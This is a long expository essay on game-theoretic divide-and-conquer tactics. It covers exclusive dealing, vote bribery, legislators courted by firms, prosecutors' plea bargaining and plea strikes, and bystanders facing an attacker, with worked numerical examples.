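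With unequal offers, the monopolist can succeed even against customers who coordinate perfectly, but it has to pay some of them. In *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal 2022), whose model includes Segal and Whinston's as a special case, the monopolist pays just enough customers in full and gives the rest nothing. These offers are selective, meaning that they treat agents differently or that their value to one agent depends on what the others do. Signing is dominant for the 86 customers who get slightly more than 11, and they lose nothing by it. The other 14 bear the whole loss. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because most customers have no reason to wish that everybody had refused.

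The monopolist can do better still by approaching the customers one at a time, in public. Rasmusen and colleagues give an example with 100 customers in which the monopolist needs 90 signatures, each customer loses 14, and the monopolist earns 10 per customer. Compensating 90 customers in full would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000.

Suppose, however, that the monopolist pays the first 70 customers 14 each, or 980 in total. It now needs 20 more signatures from the remaining 30 customers. If the next ten refuse, it will pay the last 20 customers 14 each, because that costs 280 and secures a profit of 300 from the 30 customers it would otherwise lose. Since the next ten cannot stop it by refusing, they sign without payment, and by the same reasoning so do the last 20. The monopolist makes 1,000, which is 20 more than it paid.

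The monopolist does not have to pay even the first 70 customers. If the first customer refuses, it can carry out the same plan with the other 99, and it can still do so after nine refusals, with 91 customers left. If a tenth refused, it would need all of the remaining 90, which would cost too much. So the tenth customer could demand 14, but only if all nine before him had refused. The ninth customer can see that refusing would only get the tenth a payment, so he signs for nothing, as does everyone before him. All 100 customers sign for nothing, and together they lose 1,400 while the monopolist makes 1,000.

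When the offers are public and made one at a time, this is the only equilibrium, and with less favourable numbers the only equilibrium is that nobody signs. But signing is not a dominant strategy, because a customer who knew enough others were going to refuse would refuse too. The prediction also depends on each customer working backwards through a long chain of other people's decisions and trusting all of them to do the same.

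*Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies a party that wants to sign up many agents. If it can approach each agent only once, it makes good offers to some of them at the same time, then goes to the others in turn with offers close to the worst they could get anywhere. If it can return to the same agent repeatedly, there are several equilibria. In some of these, the agents can hold it off for a while, but they always give in eventually. The delay can become extremely long as the discount factor (how much an agent values the next round relative to this one, from 0 to 1) approaches 1, but the agents still get less than they would if they were free of the party altogether.

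One large buyer can change the result. Chen and Zápal call a buyer a veto buyer if the monopolist cannot exclude the rival without that buyer's signature. Suppose there are two small buyers of size 1 and a large buyer of size 3, and the rival will enter if it can serve more than 2 units of demand. For each unit of size, exclusion earns the monopolist 10 and costs the buyer 13. The large buyer is a veto buyer, so it will not sign for less than 39, its full loss from exclusion.

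If the monopolist makes all its offers at once, it pays the large buyer 39, gives the small buyers nothing, and keeps the rival out, for a net profit of 11. If it goes to the small buyers first, both sign for nothing. Each knows that if it refuses, the monopolist will have at least 40 at stake in the remaining market and will pay the large buyer 39 to keep the rival out. Once both have signed, the monopolist has only 30 at stake, so it does not pay the large buyer. The rival enters, the large buyer gets the lower price, and the monopolist makes 20 from the two small buyers, who gave up the lower price for nothing. An antitrust authority that looked only for excluded rivals would miss the harm to the small buyers.

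### The American court cases

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1998) later found that their theory did not fit the leading cases. Their working paper, also called *Naked Exclusion*, examined the three Supreme Court decisions that had done most to shape American law on exclusive dealing. In each, the seller or its contracts covered far too little of the market to deprive a rival of the customers it needed.

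- In *Jefferson Parish*, a New Orleans hospital used a single group of anaesthetists. The area had at least 20 hospitals, and about 70 per cent of patients living in one part of the city went to other ones.
- In *Standard Stations*, Standard Oil required its petrol stations to sell only its petrol. It had less than a quarter of sales in the western United States, and more than 75 competitors.
- In *Tampa Electric*, a coal company had a twenty-year contract to supply one power company. The contract covered about 1 per cent of the coal market in the southeastern United States.

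The closest match is *Lorain Journal*, a case in which a local Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The station depended on local advertisers, and each might have thought it could not save the station alone. But Rasmusen and colleagues see difficulties here too. In a small town, the advertisers should have been able to coordinate easily, though there were at least 54 of them. The station was already on the air, so advertisers who gave it up would have wanted compensation for as long as it lasted. And by one estimate the policy cost the station only about 15 per cent of its revenue, which may not have been enough to close it.

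Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston, concluded that the theory "awaits other empirical testing" and did not justify a general ban on exclusive contracts. Three cases that happened to shape the law are a poor sample of exclusive contracts, so we cannot infer from them how often the mechanism operates. Other researchers have since looked for it in laboratory experiments and market data.

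### Contracts that affect people who don't sign them

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) treats exclusive contracts, takeover bids, debt settlements and several other arrangements as cases of one general problem. One party, the principal, offers contracts to many agents, and each agent's payoff depends on the contracts the others sign as well as their own. The effect of one agent's contract on another's payoff is an externality.

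If the principal's offers are public, she has to give each agent at least what they would get by refusing while the others accept. She can therefore increase her profit by using her contracts with the other agents to make refusal less attractive. In the monopolist's case, a customer who refuses after everybody else has signed still pays the monopoly price, so he gains nothing by refusing and the monopolist need not pay him to sign. Segal shows that the principal signs up more agents than would maximize the total payoff of everybody, including her, when contracts harm those who do not sign, and fewer when contracts benefit them.

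Segal also considers a principal who can make each agent's terms depend on how the others reply. The principal then chooses the outcome with the largest total payoff and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. Economists call such an outcome efficient, but the total includes the principal's own profit, so the agents may all be worse off than if none of them had dealt with her.

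This scheme works by making each agent pivotal, meaning that the agent's own choice decides the collective outcome. Segal doubts that it would work with many agents. If each reply has a small chance of going astray, for example because a letter gets lost, then in a large enough group no single reply decides the outcome, which becomes inefficient again.

In Segal's model of public offers, accepting only has to be an agent's best choice when the others accept, so submission may be just one of several equilibria. A principal who wants to be certain of submission can tie each agent's reward to what the others do, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two research traditions that study such schemes. This can make compliance dominant for everyone, on equal terms and with bonuses as small as she likes. If she can tie a reward only to the agent's own action,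 or to the joint result, she may have to treat identical agents unequally. In a scheme devised by the economist Eyal Winter, the first agent gets enough to make working worthwhile even alone, the second gets enough to make it worthwhile if the first works, and so on.

This second method is often called divide and conquer. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan derives the best order for ranking the agents in a large class of such problems. Accepting is then a dominant strategy for the first agent, and each later agent can work out that those ranked higher will accept.

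Agents near the bottom of the ranking accept poor terms because they know that others have received good ones, so keeping offers secret can defeat the scheme. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can occur when offers are public, but not when offers are private and an agent who gets an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about what the others have been offered.

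### A bribe that nobody collects

A demanding party that can make its offers depend on other people's choices does not need unequal terms or publicity. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green field together. A developer who plans to cover it with houses offers them a very low price. The sale goes ahead if at least two vote yes. Suppose each neighbour would lose 10 from the sale. Without a further offer, they would vote it down.

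Suppose the developer makes each neighbour an offer that depends on whether their vote is pivotal. A yes vote is pivotal if exactly one of the other two neighbours also votes yes. The table gives one neighbour's payoff under two such offers.

| | Neither other votes yes | One other votes yes | Both others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote no** | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Vote yes, no bribe on offer** | 0 | −10 | −10 |
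| **Vote yes, offered 10.01 if pivotal** | 0 | 0.01 | −10 |
| **Vote yes, offered 0.01 in any case and 10 more if pivotal** | 0.01 | 0.01 | −9.99 |

An earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000), uses the offer in the third row. Voting yes is then weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than voting no and sometimes better. If all three neighbours vote yes, no single vote is pivotal, and the developer gets the field without paying any bribe. But if they all vote no, none of them gains by switching, so joint refusal is still an equilibrium.

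The offer in the last row removes it. Voting yes is now better than voting no by 0.01 whatever the others do, so it is strictly dominant. All three vote yes and each loses 9.99, although each would have lost nothing if all had refused. Dal Bó calls this a "multilateral prisoners' dilemma", and it is one in the full sense of the term. Even if the neighbours promise each other beforehand to vote no, each will still gain by breaking the promise. The offers also work if made secretly, since no neighbour needs to know what the others have been offered.

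The developer pays 0.03 in total for a sale that costs the neighbours 30. If a single owner stood to lose 10, the developer would have to pay at least 10. The committee is much easier to bribe here than an individual, because no member controls the outcome. The same scheme works for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, each neighbour who votes yes when the others do is pivotal, so the developer has to cover all of their losses.

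The scheme works only if the developer can see how each neighbour voted and the neighbours believe that she will pay. If she can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote, whatever the others do, Dal Bó shows that she must fully compensate two of the three neighbours, which costs her about 20. That is still less than the 30 the three lose in total, so a project worth 25 to her would go ahead even though it does more harm than good. She also has to pay more if people dislike the act of voting yes, perhaps because they have to answer to their constituents. If each neighbour needs 2 to make up for this, she has to spend at least 6.

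The neighbours may also doubt that the developer would pay 10 to a pivotal voter if the sale were worth little to her. The earlier version of the paper considers voters who ignore any set of offers that add up to more than she stands to gain. If the offers are public, she can still get the field for almost nothing as long as the sale is worth more to her than the combined losses of two of the neighbours, here 20. A party that could afford to buy a majority therefore may not need to buy one. She may even benefit if the neighbours overestimate her wealth.

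A briber may be able to buy votes cheaply even if her offers don't depend on how other people vote. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a committee of three. Each member would lose an amount between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed, with all amounts equally likely, and only that member knows the amount. The briber offers a fixed sum for each yes vote. She wants the proposal to be certain to pass, even though the members will settle on the equilibrium in which it is least likely to pass.

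If she bribes only two members, she needs both votes, so she has to offer each of them 1, for a total of 2. Bribing all three is cheaper. Suppose members vote yes when their loss is below some cutoff v. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is then 2v(1 − v), so a member whose loss is exactly v expects to lose v × 2v(1 − v) by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, its value when v is two thirds. If each bribe is slightly larger than that, no cutoff below 1 is an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is for all three to vote yes. The three bribes cost about 8/9 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two members. Voting yes is not dominant, because a member with a large loss who knew that their vote was pivotal would vote no.

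### Legislators who court a firm

Dal Bó's developer has to promise money, and in most democracies paying legislators for their votes is illegal. Dahm, Dur and Glazer (2012), in *How a firm can induce legislators to adopt a bad policy*, describe a firm that wins votes for a tariff without paying anyone. The tariff would harm every district, but the firm plans to build a factory in one of them. A legislator who votes for the tariff improves their district's chance of getting the factory.

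Suppose nine legislators all want the factory, which is worth 10 to the district that gets it. The tariff needs five votes to pass and costs each district 12. The firm picks at random among the districts whose legislators voted yes, or among all nine if nobody did.

| Other legislators voting yes | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 |
| 8 | −12 | −10.9 |

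Each legislator does better by voting yes unless exactly four others do, in which case a fifth yes would pass the tariff. So all nine voting yes is an equilibrium, and each district loses 10.9, although each would have had an expected gain of 1.1 if all had voted no. Unlike the customers' joint refusal, all nine voting no is not an equilibrium, because any one legislator could then win the factory by voting yes with no risk of passing the tariff. The tariff does fail in another equilibrium, where four vote yes and five vote no, because a yes from any of the five would pass it. But all nine would rather be among the four. Dahm and colleagues think all nine voting yes is more likely, because nothing in the situation determines which legislators should hold back.

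Submission is therefore only one of several equilibria when the tariff costs 12. It becomes strictly dominant, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, when the tariff costs less than 2, which is the value of a one-in-five chance at the factory. In general, with n districts, the tariff has to cost less than 2/(n + 1) times the value of the factory. Dahm and colleagues are mostly interested in tariffs that cost a district more than the factory is worth, and submission is never dominant for those.

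If the legislators vote in turn, a tariff as costly as this one fails. The first four vote yes, and the other five vote no because each of them can see that one more yes would pass it. Approaching people one at a time helped the monopolist because it could afford to pay a customer whose refusal would have mattered, whereas the firm has only one factory to offer. Dahm and colleagues add that real legislatures seldom vote in turn. Even in an American roll call, members can change their votes until the count closes.

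The firm's implicit offer is more believable than the developer's promise because the firm does not have to commit itself to anything. In the model, the firm would rather build where it is welcome, but it does not know which districts want the factory. A vote for the tariff is evidence that a district wants it, so the firm gains by building there even after it has its tariff. This result depends on what the firm infers from the votes. In another equilibrium, the legislators who want the factory vote against the tariff, the firm expects them to, and the tariff fails.

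Both voting models could help explain why interest groups spend so little on politics compared with what they seem to get from it, a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972. Dal Bó cites American data in which the benefits to certain groups were about 10,000 times what they spent. But groups would also spend little if contributions did not buy much. Dahm and colleagues cite a review of nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and legislators' votes, in which roughly three quarters of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant or went in the wrong direction.

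Dahm and colleagues also quote Lawrence O'Brien, who worked with Congress for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He recalled that members hoped to get a National Football League team for their states, and that the league put off its decisions about new teams while it had bills before Congress. He said "expansion was effectively played off against legislation, to the benefit of the NFL". This is one insider's memory of the kind of bargaining in the model. The members were in a dilemma only if they also preferred that the league's bills fail, and some may have been happy to pass them anyway.

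## Threats made to one agent at a time

An extortionist able to wreck only one shop could collect 980 from ten shopkeepers if they distrusted one another. If he announces an order, he no longer needs their distrust. Suppose he tells the whole street that, of the shops whose owners refuse to pay, he will wreck only the one nearest the corner. As before, losing a shop costs its owner 100, and each payment costs every shopkeeper 1. Whatever the others do, the owner of the corner shop loses 100 by refusing and less than that by paying a tribute below 99, so he pays. The owner next door then faces the same choice, so she pays too, and so on to the end of the street. At a tribute of 98 the extortionist still collects 980, even if all ten trust each other completely.

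### The prosecutor's list

American prosecutors also have many defendants to threaten with trial but can try only a few of them. Crespo (2022), in *No Justice, No Pleas*, quotes the head prosecutor of a large city, whose office files about 7,000 felony cases a year and can manage 400 to 500 trials. Most of the other convictions come from plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. In 2012 the Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas accounted for 97 per cent of convictions in federal courts and 94 per cent in state courts.

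In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, the law professors Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) ask why so many defendants give in to a threat that the prosecutor could not carry out against most of them. A reputation for toughness doesn't explain this, because everybody knows the prosecutor lacks the money to live up to it. They compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one opponent with a single bullet. If the soldiers charge together, they win, losing one man at most. But the opponent threatens to shoot whoever charges first, so each soldier would rather let the others go ahead, and the whole battalion surrenders.

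To get the same result, the prosecutor needs a priority list that the defendants know about. She usually doesn't have to publish it, since a defendant charged with murder can guess that he ranks above one charged with manslaughter, who ranks above any thief. In an invented example, a prosecutor has four defendants and the resources for only one trial. The figures are years in prison.

| Defendant | Expected sentence at trial | Plea offer | Sentence if all four refuse |
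|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 10 |

A is at the top of the list and will stand trial if he refuses, so he takes the 9 years. The prosecutor can now use her one trial on B, so he takes the 5 years. C and D give in for the same reason. She ends up with 18 years of sentences without holding a trial. If all four had refused, she would have got 10 years from A, and the other three would have gone free.

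Despite the article's title, this is not a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense. A does better by pleading than he would if everyone refused. B, C and D would prefer that everyone refuse, but pleading is not a dominant strategy for them. B, for example, should plead only if A does. The list gives A a dominant strategy, and everyone else's best choice follows in turn. Defendants also have less to work out than the people who received the monopolist's one-at-a-time offers, because each defendant only has to notice that everyone above him on the list has pleaded.

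Without a clear order of prosecution, the defendants may be in a stag hunt. Suppose A has pleaded, the prosecutor can afford only one trial, and B and C each expect 6 years if tried but don't know which of them she would choose. If both refuse a plea offer of 5 years, each has an even chance of going free and an expected sentence of 3 years, so they can hold out if they trust each other. If she could afford to try them both, both would plead. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that clarity is a substitute for money, and that a prosecutor with a very small budget should make her priorities very plain. According to the 2009 paper of the same title, on which their article is based, she can also create conflicts of interest among the defendants by choosing when to make her offers and to whom.

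In the example, plea bargaining hurts B, C and D, who would not have been prosecuted without it. Its supporters say that it cannot hurt defendants, because it adds an option and leaves them free to go to trial, but that is true only of A. Yet Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar do not claim that defendants would be better off if plea bargaining ended. The prosecutor's budget is small partly because pleas are cheap. If defendants stopped pleading guilty, the state would probably pay for more trials, or make trials cheaper, rather than let most suspects go. With money for four trials, the prosecutor in the example would get a total of 22 years from the four defendants, more than she got from their pleas.

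The roles reverse when one defendant faces many plaintiffs, a case Spier and Che analyse in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*. Suppose three people each have a claim worth 10 against the same company, and a trial costs 12 no matter how many of them sue. If they sue together and share the cost, each gets 6, for a total of 18. The company offers one of them slightly more than 6, which is better than a joint suit. The remaining two would get only 4 each by suing together, so the company offers one of them slightly more than 4. The last plaintiff would have to spend 12 to win 10, and so settles for almost nothing. Together, the plaintiffs get about 10 instead of 18. Spier and Che find that plaintiffs do worse still when there are more of them and when the offers come one after another.

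### Plea strikes

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar doubt that defendants could organise a joint refusal. Most defendants have never met each other, the prosecutor can start bargaining before she files charges, and no court would enforce a promise to reject a plea. Even a binding pledge would probably fail. If a lawyer asked the four defendants to sign one, A would decline because he would be the one to stand trial. That would put B at the top of the list, so he would decline too.

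Crespo, a Harvard law professor and former public defender, thinks this is too pessimistic. The essay develops an idea of Susan Burton, an organiser who had been in prison herself, which the writer Michelle Alexander publicised in *The New York Times* in 2012. Burton wondered what would happen if thousands of defendants all insisted on the trial that the Constitution promises them. In most places between 1 and 5 per cent of cases go to trial, and the courts are already full. Persuading 5 per cent of the remaining defendants to refuse a plea deal would roughly double the number of trials where the rate is 5 per cent, and multiply it by about six where the rate is 1 per cent.

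Crespo's main complaint is that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar leave out organisers. A "plea union" could recruit people before the police arrest them, because arrests are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. By one count in 1992, three quarters of New York State's prisoners came from seven neighbourhoods of New York City. The union could see which members pleaded guilty, because defendants enter their pleas in open court. If thousands refused to plead guilty at the same time, a prosecutor might not have time to go through them one by one before the courts were overwhelmed. Crespo answers the point about bigger budgets by arguing that breaking even a small strike would take an enormous amount of money, and that local governments dislike raising taxes for law enforcement. This reply is weaker for federal cases, because the Department of Justice can send in prosecutors from elsewhere, as it did when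 a Supreme Court ruling flooded the courts in Oklahoma with cases.

Even if a strike overloaded the courts, the prosecutor could still choose whom to try. She would probably choose the people facing the most serious charges, and the others would go free. In the example, A would have to give up one year to save B, C and D nine years between them, so they would have good reason to compensate him, if they could find something he would accept in exchange for a year in prison. As Crespo points out, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar agree that such payments could defeat the prosecutor's strategy. A union might support the families of members who go to prison. It might also begin with a single class of minor offences, where the defendants differ less and the prosecutor's order is less obvious.

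The best evidence that a strike can work comes from protesters. Police in Washington arrested 230 people at a demonstration against President Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2017, and prosecutors charged them with crimes that included felony conspiracy. The city's courts had held only 226 jury trials in the previous year. More than half of the defendants signed an agreement to stand together in demanding trials. Twenty pleaded guilty, and the prosecutors won no convictions against the others, most of whom never stood trial. But the prosecutors later came under investigation for withholding evidence that helped the defence, so the agreement may not have been the only reason the cases collapsed. Crespo also accepts that protesters with a common cause are unlike people who share only a courthouse. Since all 230 faced charges over the same event, the prosecutors probably also had no obvious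 order in which to threaten them.

### What a lawyer owes each client

Defence lawyers seem well placed to organise a strike, because they know many of the defendants and meet the same prosecutors every day. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar repeat a story that a New York public defender told the legal scholar Albert Alschuler. Some prosecutors had decided that forgery was worse than robbery, found that forgery defendants would no longer plead guilty to felonies, and "quickly came back to their senses". But in the example, A's lawyer would have to steer him towards ten years when he could have nine. Professional rules require lawyers to be loyal to the individual client rather than to defendants as a group, and to explain every serious plea offer.

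Alschuler also described a lawyer who, after a judge gave one client a harsh sentence, demanded jury trials for every other client on the day's list, apparently without asking any of them. Crespo condemns this and concludes that defendants and organisers would have to lead a strike themselves. But Crespo also sees a danger that lawyers will discourage defendants from acting together, because public defenders learn to protect each client from everybody else, including other defendants. Crespo admits that it would have felt natural, as a public defender, to warn one of the inauguration protesters against trusting the group. A lawyer whose client has joined a plea union may serve that client best by supporting the union.

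Lawyers in San Diego resisted without sacrificing clients, according to *Resisting Mass Immigrant Prosecutions* (2024), by a federal public defender who worked there at the time. Under a programme called Operation Streamline, federal courts along the Mexican border had for years taken guilty pleas from people who had crossed illegally, sometimes a hundred in one hearing. When the programme reached San Diego in July 2018, prosecutors planned to bring up to 100 cases a day. The lawyers raised objections that kept the court sitting late into the evening, and got their clients out on bail. A charity and private individuals paid the bail for most of them. By October the government had deported more than 1,000 of these defendants and dropped their cases. It then stopped deporting people on bail. At least 86 cases went to trial, and defendants won at least 20 of them. The Justice Department later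 found that one misdemeanour case could take up to 60 hours of prosecutors' time, and the prosecutors never came near 100 cases a day.

Bail was important because it changed what each client could expect from refusing to plead guilty. A defendant in jail might plead guilty to get out sooner, but one who is out on bail can fight the charge with much less hardship and may want to stay in the country. *Resisting Mass Immigrant Prosecutions* therefore advises lawyers to look for cases in which a client can safely insist on a trial. This avoids the ethical conflict only where such cases exist, and a client held in jail may still do better by pleading guilty.

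### The bystander's problem

Unlike people on a prosecutor's list, who know they are on it, someone who watches an attack on a neighbour may not know whether she is next. Martin Niemöller, a German pastor, gave the best-known account of this position. The speaker in his lines kept quiet when the Nazis came for the socialists, because he was not a socialist, and again when they came for the trade unionists and then the Jews. When they came for him, "there was no one left to speak for me".

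Che and colleagues model an attacker with two possible victims, a first victim and a bystander. The attacker would gain between 0 and 1 from conquering each of them, and never more from the bystander than from the first victim. Only the attacker knows the two amounts, but everyone knows that each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by c.

In their worked case, if we set the loss from being conquered at 10, fighting costs a victim 4 in itself. The attacker beats a lone victim 80 per cent of the time and two together 20 per cent of the time. So a victim loses 10 by surrendering, 12 on average by fighting alone, and 6 by fighting alongside the other. Events go in this order:

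1. The attacker decides whether to attack the first victim.
2. The first victim surrenders or fights. If she fights, the bystander sees it and decides whether to join her.
3. Unless the two have fought together, the attacker decides whether to attack the bystander, who would then be alone.

Suppose the bystander knows that she is next. She will lose 10 if she stays out and 6 if she joins the fight, so she joins. The first victim foresees this and fights. With full information, then, the attacker cannot pick off both victims in turn.

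If the bystander is unsure whether she is next, her expected loss from staying out is 10 times the probability that she is, and her expected loss from joining the fight is still 6. She stays out if that probability is at most 0.6. Che and colleagues call this threshold κ (kappa). In general, κ = (p₂ℓ + d)/ℓ, where ℓ is the loss from conquest, d is the loss from fighting itself and p₂ is the attacker's chance of beating both victims together. When the probability is below κ, the first victim knows that she would fight alone, so she surrenders.

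The bystander has to work out from the attack itself how likely she is to be next. If the first victim is going to surrender, the bystander can infer only that the victim was worth at least c, the cost of an attack, to the attacker. The bystander will be next if she is also worth at least c. In the worked case the attacker's two gains are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first victim is whichever agent is worth more. Both are worth attacking with probability (1 − c)², and at least one is with probability 1 − c², so the bystander's chance of being next is (1 − c)²/(1 − c²) = (1 − c)/(1 + c). When c is 0.5, that chance is one in three, and she loses 3.3 on average by staying out but would lose 6 by joining.

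Her choice fits neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Staying out is not a dominant strategy, because she would join if she learned that she was next. She also does not fear standing alone, as a stag hunter does, because she has already seen the first victim fight. In both games the agents prefer joint refusal to joint submission, but given what she knows, she does not. Che and colleagues chose the order of moves to isolate this problem. If the victims decided at the same time, the stag hunter's fear would return, and both problems are probably present in many real attacks.

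### Why a costlier attack can be easier to get away with

The table repeats the worked case for different costs of attack. Its second column gives the risk the bystander would infer if she expected the first victim to surrender.

| Cost of an attack | Inferred risk of being next | Response to an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | Both fight | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 67% | Both fight | 0 |
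| 0.24 | 61% | Both fight | 0 |
| Just above 0.25 | Just under 60% | First victim surrenders | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 33% | First victim surrenders | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 11% | First victim surrenders | 0.36 |

At low costs, raising the cost deters attacks, as we would expect. The victims fight together, and at a cost of 0.2 or above no attacker finds a war against both worthwhile. But at a cost of 0.25 the probability of an attack jumps from 0 to 0.9375, and the probability that the bystander herself is attacked jumps from 0 to 0.5625.

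A stronger deterrent puts off attackers who have only a modest interest in the first victim. Those who attack anyway must have a strong interest in her, and they are less likely to have as strong an interest in the bystander. The bystander therefore has more reason to think that the attacker has some special quarrel with the first victim. A norm can deter attackers as well as an expense can. If people regard invading a neighbour as unthinkable, they may suppose that anyone who does it had an exceptional reason. Che and colleagues mention Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. In both cases, the aggressor presented its action as a particular claim.

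At costs above 0.25, the table assumes that the victims surrender, but they might not. If everyone expects them to fight together, nobody will attack at these costs, and a bystander who did see an attack could take it for the start of a campaign and join in. Surrender and joint resistance are both equilibria, and they differ in what the bystander infers from an attack. Che and colleagues also describe an equilibrium in between, where the victims resist only some of the time. In that equilibrium the jump at 0.25 is just as large, but at higher costs there are fewer attacks than if the victims always surrendered. An attacker who hopes to isolate a victim may then meet joint resistance, which is how Che and colleagues interpret Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

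The result also depends on the attacker being able to reach the bystander whatever happens to the first victim. If the attacker has to defeat the first victim before moving on, the first victim might end the danger by fighting alone, so staying out is safer for the bystander. In the worked case, the bystander then stays out at any risk up to 75 per cent, so the first victim can be left to surrender once the loss from an attack reaches about 0.14, rather than 0.25.

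### Salami tactics, speeches and treaties

Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, described how he had removed his opponents a slice at a time, by what he called "salami tactics". This is easiest when the victims' fates look unconnected. If the attacker always valued both victims equally, any attack would prove that the bystander was next, and she would always join. The weaker the link, the lower the risk she infers, and each Hungarian faction could see the attack on another as a separate quarrel. (In the equilibrium where the victims resist only some of the time, though, a closer link can lead to more attacks, because less resistance is then enough to keep the bystander undecided.)

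A publicly known reason to attack the first victim in particular has a similar effect. Suppose an attack costs 0.24, so that the victims would otherwise fight together. If everybody knows that the attacker has an old territorial claim worth an extra 0.1, the inferred risk falls from 61 to 59 per cent, which is just enough to keep the bystander out.

Attackers can try to create this impression by what they say, and early victims can try to dispel it. The model treats rhetoric as a truthful signal of whether the attacker values the first victim much more than the bystander. Suppose the cost is 0.2, where joint resistance deters everybody, and the bystander learns that the gap between the two values is more than 0.7. Her risk falls to 11 per cent and she stays out, so the attackers with a gap that large, about 9 per cent of all possible attackers, can now attack unopposed. A signal that the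 two values are close can bring the bystander in at costs where she would otherwise stay out. Volodymyr Zelenskyy was trying to send that sort of signal when he told European audiences that Russian weapons firing at Ukraine were already pointing at its neighbours.

The assumption that the attacker is truthful is a serious limit, since an attacker with wide ambitions has the most to gain from claiming narrow ones. At Munich in 1938, Hitler presented the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia with many ethnic Germans, as a limited grievance and promised to make no further territorial claims. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, hoped that conceding it would prevent a wider war. Che and colleagues treat this as a possible case of wishful thinking, in which a bystander finds it painful to believe she is next and so settles on a more comforting estimate. They add that Britain also had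 military and domestic reasons for the concession, and cite a study for the view that appeasement was mainly a way to buy time.

These historical cases illustrate the model but are poor evidence for how often it applies. Munich and Niemöller's lines are famous because the attacker went on to the next victim. Bystanders who stayed out of a quarrel that really was local have little reason to write about it. In the worked case, at a cost of 0.5, there are two such bystanders for every one who turns out to be the next victim.

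A treaty can lead the bystander either to join or to stay out. At a cost of 0.5, joining leaves her 2.7 worse off than staying out, so she will join if a collective-defence treaty sets a penalty for desertion greater than 2.7. Nobody would then attack, because even the most ambitious attacker would expect to gain only 0.4 from a war that costs 1. Neither victim would have to fight.

A neutrality treaty between the attacker and the bystander can do the reverse. Suppose an attack costs 0.2, and whichever side breaks the treaty loses 0.1. Attacking the bystander now costs 0.3, so when the first victim comes under attack, the bystander's risk of being next is only 51 per cent. She expects to lose 5.1 by staying out and 6.1 by joining, which would break the treaty, so she stays out. Before the treaty, joint resistance deterred every attack. Now the first victim comes under attack with probability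 0.96 and the bystander with probability 0.49, so even the bystander, who signed the treaty for protection, is less safe. Che and colleagues compare this to the 1939 non-aggression pact between Germany and the Soviet Union. The pact made the attack on Poland look like a limited war, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later.

A bystander may also stay out of a conflict because she has protection of her own. If an ally will probably help her when her turn comes, she can wait, leaving the first victim to resist alone. Che and colleagues suggest that Russia may have expected little resistance on Ukraine's behalf from neighbours that NATO already protected. They do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the invasion or that its members were indifferent to Ukraine, which received broad Western support.

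## What makes refusal stable: rules, contracts and repeated play

A collective-defence treaty can keep a bystander from deserting her neighbour by making desertion worse for her than helping. The two shopkeepers could try the same thing. When the tribute is 2, the possible loss is 10 and the spillover is 2, a shopkeeper loses 4 if she alone pays, 5 if both refuse, 6 if both pay and 12 if she alone refuses. To get out of this prisoner's dilemma, they have to change some of these losses or make one shopkeeper's choice depend on the other's.

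### Penalties for paying

The shopkeepers could agree that anyone who pays the extortionist also forfeits a penalty. A shopkeeper whose neighbour refuses saves 1 by paying, so a penalty above 1 makes refusing the better choice for him. If his neighbour pays, he saves 6 by paying too, so refusal becomes dominant only when the penalty is above 6.

| Penalty | Situation | How sure a shopkeeper must be that the other will refuse |
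|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No degree of trust is enough |
| 2 | Stag hunt | More than 80 per cent |
| 4 | Stag hunt | More than 40 per cent |
| 5 | Stag hunt | More than 20 per cent |
| Above 6 | Refusal is dominant | No trust needed |

For a penalty f between 1 and 6, refusing is a shopkeeper's better choice only if the probability that the other also refuses is at least (6 − f)/5. With a penalty of 2, that probability is 80%, so the penalty keeps both shopkeepers refusing only if they already trust each other.

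*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) gives the general rule that the penalty must exceed both T − R, the gain from breaking ranks, and P − S, the loss avoided by not refusing alone. Only one of the shopkeepers needs a penalty that large. If he would forfeit 7, he will refuse whatever the other does. The other, knowing this, needs a penalty of only slightly more than 1. Neither pays a penalty if the agreement works.

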